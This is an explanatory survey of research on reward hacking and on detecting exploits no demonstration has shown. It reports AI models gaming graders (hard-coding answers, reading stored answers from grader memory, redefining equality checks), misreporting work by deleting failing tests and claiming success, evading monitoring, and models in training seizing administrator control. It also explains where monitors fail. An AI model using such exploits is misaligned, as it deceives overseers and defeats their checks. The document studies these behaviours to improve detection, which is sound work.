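# Detecting reward hacks that no demonstration or peer has shown

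## What reward hacking is and what makes an exploit unseen

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score without doing the job that the score stands for. In a standard example, designers wanted a program that would race well in a boat-racing video game and trained it on the game's points, but it learned to speed in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this case alongside recent ones from coding, such as a model that planned, in its written reasoning, to make a checking function "always return true". The boat program learned to circle without a demonstration to copy, and a developer trying to catch such behaviour may also have no earlier example to compare it with.

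In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour actions that bring more of it. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. A *rollout* is the record of one attempt at a task. The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises, such as the score for passing a set of tests, and the *true reward* is what the designers want, which the proxy measures imperfectly. *Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the intended task. An *exploit* is one way of doing this, and a *loophole* is the flaw it uses.

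Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the idea its first formal definition. In their notation a policy π gives, for each state of the world, a probability for every possible action. A rollout yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is the sum of the terms γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value J(π) is the average return over the rollouts that π produces. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

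J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the first score and lowers the second. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner cares equally about all three. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

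Such harmless omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any proxy therefore leaves room for some exploit. A developer cannot use the theorem to identify that exploit or to determine whether training will reach it.

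*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is flawed, as with the boat, from cases where the reward is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. A simulated body that uses a physics glitch to scoot along the ground, when its designers wanted it to walk, belongs to the second group. Designers can fix the first kind of problem by rewriting the reward and the second by fixing the environment, though the boundary between them is fuzzy, according to the paper.

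Agents also learn from others. A *demonstration* is a record of someone doing the task, and *imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. A *peer* is another agent on the same or similar tasks whose behaviour the learner or its overseers can observe. The *coverage* of a set of demonstrations or peer observations is the range of situations and actions it contains. A *monitor* is a person, program or model that examines rollouts for exploits. A monitor that learned from examples also has a coverage, determined by those examples.

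### Unseen by whom

An exploit is unseen only relative to some body of evidence, and three matter here. The first is the demonstrations, training examples and peer behaviour that the agent learned from. The second is what the monitor was trained on or built to look for. The third is what the designers know, including loopholes they have read about but never seen in their own systems.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) built a coding benchmark, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, from 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They planted a folder named "admin" in each one, containing the reference solution and the tests. Small programs logged every access to those files. An agent that opens the folder and copies the solution passes the tests without solving the task.

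If such an agent had learned only from programmers who did the work honestly, the exploit would be unseen in the agent's evidence. The designers know about it because they planted the folder, and the file watchers are in effect set up to catch it. If the designers replaced the watchers with a model trained to spot programs with hard-coded answers, the exploit would be new to that monitor. The final program would also contain little evidence of it, since a copied reference solution is correct code. The same rollout can therefore be unseen to the agent, familiar to the designers, and either one to the monitor, depending on which monitor they installed.

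Conversely, an exploit can be familiar to models and their peers but unseen by the designers. Rogero recounts that for over two months in 2026, OpenAI's models, while in training, exploited an internal software-management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. The company learned of it when the system crashed in early July.

With large language models, the hardest thing to establish is that the agent hasn't seen an exploit, because the training text includes much of the public internet, where people discuss many kinds of cheating. Exploits that the designers haven't seen are difficult to study for a different reason. An experimenter needs an answer key to score a detector, so nearly every experiment on "unseen" exploits uses ones that the experimenter already knows and has withheld from the agent or the monitor. Applying the results to exploits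 nobody has yet described requires extrapolation.

### New instances and new types

How much a detector must extrapolate depends on how new the exploit is. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of whether coding agents will report faulty tasks when given a channel to do so, describes two instances of one type of exploit, hard-coding answers. In one, the agent opens the file of test cases and writes a program that returns those exact outputs. In the other, it opens no file and special-cases a worked example from the problem statement. A monitor that watches for access to the test file would miss the second, while one that reads the submitted program could catch both, because the program contains the hard-coded answers in each case.

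Deleting a failing test and then reporting success is a different type of exploit from special-casing. The program may contain no hard-coded answers, so a detector that looks for special-casing can miss it.

The boundaries between types of exploit depend on the taxonomy. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts the exploits of tool-using agents into six categories, one of which combines hard-coded answers, programs that branch on file names, and partial solutions that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts by what the policy exploits, such as surface features like length and flattery, the evaluator, or the environment of tools and tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) divides earlier categories more finely. The same exploit can be a new type in a fine taxonomy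 and an instance of a known type in a coarse one, so a claim that a detector generalises to new types means little unless the taxonomy is specified. An unfamiliar rollout may also be a legitimate new solution rather than an exploit.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can also create a loophole. Roth and colleagues told the model GLM-5.2 not to read the content of the planted folder. In one rollout, after running the solution and test scripts there, it reasoned that the instruction forbade reading them but not running them.

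### Detecting an exploit and preventing it

Detecting an exploit means recognising it in a rollout, while preventing it means stopping the agent from using it or benefiting from it. The file watchers in the terminal benchmark only detect exploits, so the agent can still read the solution, copy it and pass. Roth and colleagues tested prevention separately by adding a line to the agent's instructions and making it more specific each time.

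| Instruction to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol, share of tasks with an exploit |
|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% |
| Some vulnerability may exist; avoid it | 15.9% |
| An information leak may exist; avoid it | 5.7% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0% |
| Do not read the "admin" folder | 0% |

The second row is the realistic one for an exploit that the designers have not seen, because they can only give a general warning. The general warning roughly halved the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 47.7% with no warning to 59.8% with the general one. Gemini still opened the planted files in 16.3% of tasks after an instruction that named the folder.

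Many benchmarks measure how often a model exploits a test, whereas *RH-Detect* (2026) measures whether a monitor detects exploits after they have occurred. *hacktrace* (2026), which covers monitors for code generation, also distinguishes shortcut attempts from successful exploits. An agent may try to special-case the tests and fail, and a monitor trained only on successful exploits may learn to overlook such attempts.

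*hacktrace* points out that trying to prevent reward hacks by penalising whatever a detector flags during training creates a feedback loop, because optimisation changes the behaviour that the detector must detect. The detector's measured accuracy on an earlier policy is then weak evidence of its accuracy on the policy it has helped to train.

### Measuring a detector

Most monitors give each rollout a suspicion score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of exploits flagged, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest rollouts flagged. For example, if two exploits score 0.9 and 0.6 and three honest rollouts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.8 catches one of the two exploits and flags no honest rollouts, so the true-positive rate is 50% and the false-positive rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches both exploits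 but also flags one of the three honest rollouts, which raises the rates to 100% and 33%.

*AUROC*, which some papers shorten to AUC, summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit scores above a randomly chosen honest rollout, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The five rollouts above make six pairs of one exploit and one honest rollout. The exploit scores higher in five of them, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

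A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many exploits. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score exploit rollouts and 2,352 legitimate ones. The AUROC was 0.97 when GPT-5.4 could see the agent's reasoning. When they removed all commentary and left only actions and their results, the AUROC fell only to 0.92, but the true-positive rate fell from 82% to 44% at a threshold that flags 5% of legitimate rollouts.

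This problem is worse when exploits are rare. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts containing 10 exploits, a monitor with those rates would raise about 50 false alarms. It would catch about eight of the exploits if it could read the model's reasoning and about four if it couldn't. Someone would then have to read every flagged rollout to separate the exploits from the false alarms.

Both rates are also accurate only if the labels are correct. An exploit that the designers have not recognised will probably be labelled honest in the test set, so a monitor that correctly flags it will be given a false positive. Thaman's benchmark relies on rules that check for known signs of exploitation. These rules have a false-positive rate of 6% and, according to the paper, may miss novel strategies from future models.

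### How common cheating is now

Cheating rates vary enormously between current models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网, in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026)). The samples are small. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%, so the order among the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is clear.

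Coding agents also cheat in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them and of evading monitoring in around another 2%. In one session, the agent removed a failing test that it had not managed to convert, then listed the test conversion as complete.

All of these counts cover only exploits that the tests or their monitors can detect. Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because their test records an agent as honest if it beats a task by a route outside the planted folder. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes attempted to cheat. It also treats its figures as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute,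 describes its cheating figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

The choice of exploits can even reverse how models rank. Roth and colleagues ran four models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written task and only special-casing can pass them, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark, none exceeded 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four in the planted-folder tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. Gray Swan's 0.8% likewise covers only the kinds of cheating that its 25 scenarios can bring out and its checks can catch. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for other kinds could be higher or lower.

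## How training finds an exploit nobody showed it

A learning program found a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert by accident. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. Training started from a network with about 1.7 million random parameters. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each, had every copy play one game, and merged the 50 highest scorers into the network for the next round. The algorithm had no human play to copy and learned only from the game's score.

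One of the resulting policies completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to almost a million points. The researchers could not explain why, and Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* described the bug as previously unknown. The policy could not trigger the bug reliably, and scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in starting conditions. But during training each noisy copy plays a single game, so one lucky game can be enough to put a copy among the top 50.

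An environment that weaker agents have never exploited may still contain loopholes that a stronger one will reach. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent trained to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent appeared to succeed an unprecedented 40% of the time, but it never left the first level. Instead, it found and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes every monster look like a random one at each step, and often a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit. The researchers suspected that their agent explored more deeply because its reward drew on a language model's evaluations of progress in NetHack.

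Human demonstrations did not prevent a similar failure in Minecraft. OpenAI pretrained an agent on a large collection of videos of people playing, then continued with reinforcement learning. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not made it. The player cannot use this "ghost item", but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect rewards for ghost items, so it never got the crafting table it needed to make a pickaxe. Another version of the agent, whose pretraining covered only the first few minutes of human games, did not fail in this way. Players consistently make crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes, and the researchers hypothesised that this gave the agent a stronger tendency to craft properly.

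Agents can learn an exploit even when solving the task would earn more reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had simulated needs and an easy action that reset them. The agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task, although solving it was the best strategy under their reward. In the follow-up, an algorithm searched for a better reward function in environments without the reset. When the researchers then added a free reset, the selected reward function gave no protection against it, and agents trained on that function did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

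### From a lucky success to a habit

Language models can learn exploits through a similar loop. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a grader scores each one. The algorithm calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

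Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a hard maths problem. Seven are honest but wrong, and the grader gives them 0. The eighth is a lone "{", which the grader mistakenly accepts and gives 1. The average reward is 0.125, so the "{" receives an advantage of about 2.5 and each honest attempt about −0.35. The update makes "{" slightly more likely on this problem and, because the same network answers every problem, possibly on others too. The policy then writes "{" more often in later batches, where it can earn more reward. This process doesn't require an example of the exploit, but the policy has to produce it by chance and the grader has to reward it.

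If the policy almost never produces an action, reinforcement learning can make it rarer still. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that had a default tool, a key, and could switch to a hammer when the key failed. When the pretraining data rarely showed the switch, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. When 1 in 23 decisions in the data showed the switch, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned it. The hammer was a useful tool, not an exploit, but the algorithm treats the two alike. A rare exploit can therefore become rarer before training ever rewards it, or become common after a few early successes.

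*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to describe how a behaviour spreads, based on how common it is and how far its reward exceeds the average. The model's behaviours before reinforcement learning gave some indication of how it would behave later, but their frequency could change greatly during training. The developers made better predictions when they also considered how strongly the reward function favoured each behaviour.

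### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned the same idea into a forecast that a developer can make before training. They define an exploit's *exposure* as

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate.

Here N is the number of responses the policy writes in each training step, propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the exploit, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts the exploit as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

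Suppose a run samples 256 responses per step. The policy produces one exploit in 1% of its responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9, or about 2.3 accepted responses per step. The policy produces a second exploit in 3% of its responses and the judge accepts it half the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.03 × 0.5, or about 3.8. The second exploit should become dominant sooner, although a developer who had tested only the judge would have worried more about the first.

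Lyu and colleagues tested the forecast by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared the first model's answer with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers studied 14 families of these answers and seven judges, and measured each judge's false-positive rate by submitting a string from each family as the answer to 471 problems.

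The model almost never wrote these strings by itself, so before reinforcement learning, the researchers took 2,000 of its own correct answers, replaced some with the strings, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Each family of strings made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies. A string that one policy wrote often was therefore rare in another, while the judge's tendency to wrongly reward it stayed the same. They then sampled each starting policy to measure how often it wrote the strings, and recorded the exposure scores before reinforcement learning began.

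Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. The researchers counted it from the point where an exploit's share of test answers had risen by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next test. In all 12 runs, the first exploit to take over was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of the judge's false-positive rate and the exploit's propensity. That exploit ranked first on false-positive rate in six runs, on propensity in two, and on neither in five.

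In six further runs, the researchers set the two factors against each other more directly. They seeded only two patterns in each run, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. Three of these runs had the following starting values.

| Run | Pattern | Propensity | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
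|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Claim that the answer is correct, with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| 3 | Claim that the answer is correct, with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 3 | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

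The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. The winner had the lower false-positive rate in four runs and the lower propensity in the other two.

Exposure also helps predict when exploitation begins. In the main runs, an exploit took over after 234 to 804 rewarded responses had used it, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to the exploit's exposure. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took over in these runs.

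A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its safety as a source of reward. One judge in the study was a fine-tuned version of another. It graded the policy's ordinary answers more accurately than the original did (97.9% balanced accuracy against 93.3%), but on hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. Ordinary answers are almost never just "{", so an accuracy test built from them would not reveal this difference.

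The forecast covers only the first exploit to win. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the winner by the end. An exploit spreads when the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. At first the average acceptance rate is low because most responses are failed attempts at the problem. Once the first exploit fills most of the group, the average approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often and the policy still produces it. In run 1 of the table, the judge accepted the unworked claim more often than the winner, but the policy had stopped writing it, so the winner stayed in place.

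Blocking the first exploit therefore delays reward hacking only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the original winner, another pattern took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had. Across four runs with one pattern blocked, exposure correctly identified the new winner in three. In the fourth, it pointed to a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output, so this pattern received little more reward than an average response and did not spread.

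### Why hard problems encourage exploits

All the exploitation in these experiments happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no exploit took over, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, seven had an exploit take over on the hard set alone, and none had one take over on the easy set alone.

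The explanation lies in how GRPO calculates advantage. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, the average reward is q. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is the square root of 8q(1−q)/7. An accepted response therefore has the advantage

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An accepted response's advantage is larger when acceptance is rare. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses early in training, which gave an accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. The judges accepted exploits at the same rate on both sets, but each accepted exploit changed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems because fewer honest answers succeeded there.

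Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that takes this competition into account. It replaces the judge's false-positive rate with how far that rate exceeds q, scaled by the spread of the rewards. It separated exploits that took over from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The hard and easy sets came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

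The main limitation is that the researchers planted the exploits. Before seeding, only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 families. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any exploit that took over first. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which of several available exploits takes over, but not how a policy first produces an exploit.

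Exposure grows with the number of responses per step, so a propensity that is negligible at 256 responses per step may matter in a far larger run. Measuring propensities this low takes special methods, such as the importance sampling that the research group EleutherAI has used. The forecast also requires a list of candidate exploits, since a developer can't submit an unknown string to the judge or count how often the policy writes it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger policies may find patterns outside their 14 families.

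### Predicting when exploitation takes over

Policies that start with similar habits can also diverge because of how developers train them. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems. The runs covered two known loopholes, two sizes of the Qwen3 model and 33 training recipes, which varied the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate. It defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contained an exploit.

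The initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset. Some policies that began with a higher rate took much longer to reach the 50% mark than policies that began with a lower one. Changing the training recipe also shifted the onset, even with the same starting policy. Hacking set in earlier with more attempts per problem, and also when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. The onset varied even between runs of the same recipe, because early training depends heavily on which responses the policy happens to sample.

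SimHack simulates training without a neural network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and any other outcome. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real training runs. An exploit that succeeds on one problem can raise the probability of exploits on others. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of likely onset times for the exploit.

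The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight unseen recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, because individual runs vary so much. The researchers also used SimHack to search for a safer order of problems, and found one that delayed the onset by 96.6% in real training.

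These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who kept the recipe fixed and asked which of several exploits would come first, while Deng and colleagues varied the recipe and asked when exploitation in general would become dominant. Both methods depend on a detector that recognises the exploits. SimHack classifies a rollout as hacking only if the detector flags it, so a missed exploit would count as a correct solution or as something else.

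### Exploits that spread to other exploits

In the cases described so far, the policy had to discover each exploit by chance. Learning one exploit may also make a policy more likely to use others that it has never practised. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested this with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each paired with a flawed checking program that the exploit could fool. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted program altered the test inputs to match cases with known answers. The problem descriptions contained disguised hints, so a model could in principle work out each exploit.

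The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13. When explicitly asked to look for exploits, both GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen 3 32B found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in less than 5%. The models were about equally able to find new exploits, but only GPT-OSS had acquired a general tendency to use them.

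The models could already find most of these exploits when asked, although the fine-tuning data didn't include them. Fine-tuning generally made the models find them more reliably. There were a few exceptions, including an exploit in which the program replaces the functionality under test with a mock version, which both models showed some ability to find only after fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the inclination to exploit spreads to new exploits than that the skill does.

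EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for exploits. The researchers suspect this is because Qwen does not easily carry the inclination to hack from one problem to the next, so it has to discover each exploit separately.

The key-and-hammer experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* show that a habit can spread quickly once it becomes general. When a model learned to switch tools during training, it learned the rule "after the default fails, try the other tool" and applied it in all nine variants of the task, including decisions where it had almost never tried the hammer. If exploits generalise in the same way, success with a common exploit can make the model more likely to try others, so propensities measured before training will underestimate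 the danger of the rarest ones.

### Reasoning about the grader

A capable model may also find an exploit by figuring out how its grader works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports several examples from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code computed the correct answer and then compared o3's output with it. In one attempt, o3's program searched the memory of the running scoring code for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so the program appeared to run almost instantly. In another attempt, o3 redefined the equality test so that every comparison came out true.

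A policy seems unlikely to arrive at either exploit through random variation, since each requires several correct steps in a row. The model explained the plan in its code comments. An agent from the company Sakana AI exploited a similar flaw when its program reused memory in which the reference program had left the answer. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post that collects such cases, Sakana missed the exploit, and independent researchers discovered it only after the company released the agent.

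METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in every run of one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually used one. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, which would fit the experiments on maths problems, but METR's tests cannot separate these explanations.

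The model gained no reward for cheating in these tests, because METR was evaluating it, not training it. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. On a task based on programming contests, o3 often wrote code to read stored answers that did not exist. This supports METR's inference, because a model that was only exploiting a loophole it had found in the task would not try to read answers that weren't there.

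A misunderstanding of the task does not explain the behaviour either. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched what the user intended, it answered "no" all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. Rogero reports that on one task, o3 planned an exploit in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the designer had probably intended. METR made only 20 attempts with each prompt, so the increase could be chance.

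Researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it bases its actions on what it believes its grader will reward. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The circling boat hacked its reward but had no concept of a grader. A model that avoids hard-coding test answers only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and its good behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader.

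Good behaviour of that kind looks the same as genuine good behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders, as described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task, while the other's described the reverse. They then gave both copies the same task and measured how much their behaviour differed.

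They applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of programming style.

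Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the hacking version's by 86. Practice with particular exploits seems to have taught the model to pay attention more generally to whatever the grader rewards.

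A reward-seeking model that can read or guess how a new task is graded may find and use a loophole on its first attempt, without first being rewarded for it many times. The exploit could be absent from every sample a developer had taken from other tasks. The model's written reasoning does not always give a warning either. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of rollouts but acted to suit it in 39% to 42%.

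*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The evidence that this tendency grows during ordinary training therefore comes mainly from a single run at OpenAI.

One possible reason for the difference is the variety of the training tasks. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, each exploit or honest skill works only in some environments, while reasoning about reward helps in all of them, so more diverse training favors reward-seeking even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. When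 a model learns the wrong behavior, developers often train it on a wider range of tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work on a reward-seeking model, because it earns high reward on the new tasks too as long as it correctly predicts what its graders will reward.

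## Why demonstrations cannot mark an unseen exploit as wrong

An obvious remedy for an agent that finds its own exploits is to show it how people do the task properly. But if nobody in the demonstrations used an exploit, they may contain no evidence about whether it is acceptable. The argument has three premises:

1. Demonstrations provide evidence only about the situations they cover.
2. The exploit lies outside those situations.
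3. Two reward functions that agree about everything the demonstrations cover, but disagree about the exploit, fit the demonstrations equally well.

If all three hold, the demonstrations cannot settle whether the designers want the exploit.

An agent starts at the left end of the bottom row in a grid with two rows of four squares. The exit is at the right end of that row, and a button is in the top row. Reaching the exit or pressing the button ends the attempt. In 100 demonstrations, people walk straight along the bottom row to the exit. The proxy reward is 1 for the exit and 10 for the button, so an agent trained on it will learn to press the button. If the designers want someone to press it, the true reward for doing so is also 10. If the button only triggers a fault in the scoring program, the true reward is 0. People who don't know about the button will walk to the exit in both cases,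 so another 100 demonstrations wouldn't show which true reward is correct.

### How imitators leave the demonstrated path

The simplest form of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action at each step of a demonstration. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why this can go wrong in long tasks. A policy's actions determine which situations it faces next, whereas an ordinary classifier's errors don't affect the next example. After one mistake, the policy may face a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another.

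Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, because it has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. In one sequence-prediction problem they cite, a learner with an error rate of 0.1% makes about 4.7 mistakes on average over 100 steps. If one mistake did not lead to others, the average would be 0.1.

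In their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the learner attempts the task, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. If a learner in the grid strayed into the top row, the expert might tell it to go back down. The demonstrations would then cover the square with the button, but only after a learner had reached it. An imitator has little reason to go there, while an agent that earns 10 for pressing the button has a strong one. The expert's answer is also only an action, so an expert who didn't know what the button did might give the same answer as one who knew it was a fault.

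Later work changed the estimate of how fast errors grow. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the task's length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner searches a sufficiently simple set of policies that includes the expert's. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

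*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without such assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if the learner can question the expert. For robots and other systems with continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem appears milder when states and actions are discrete.

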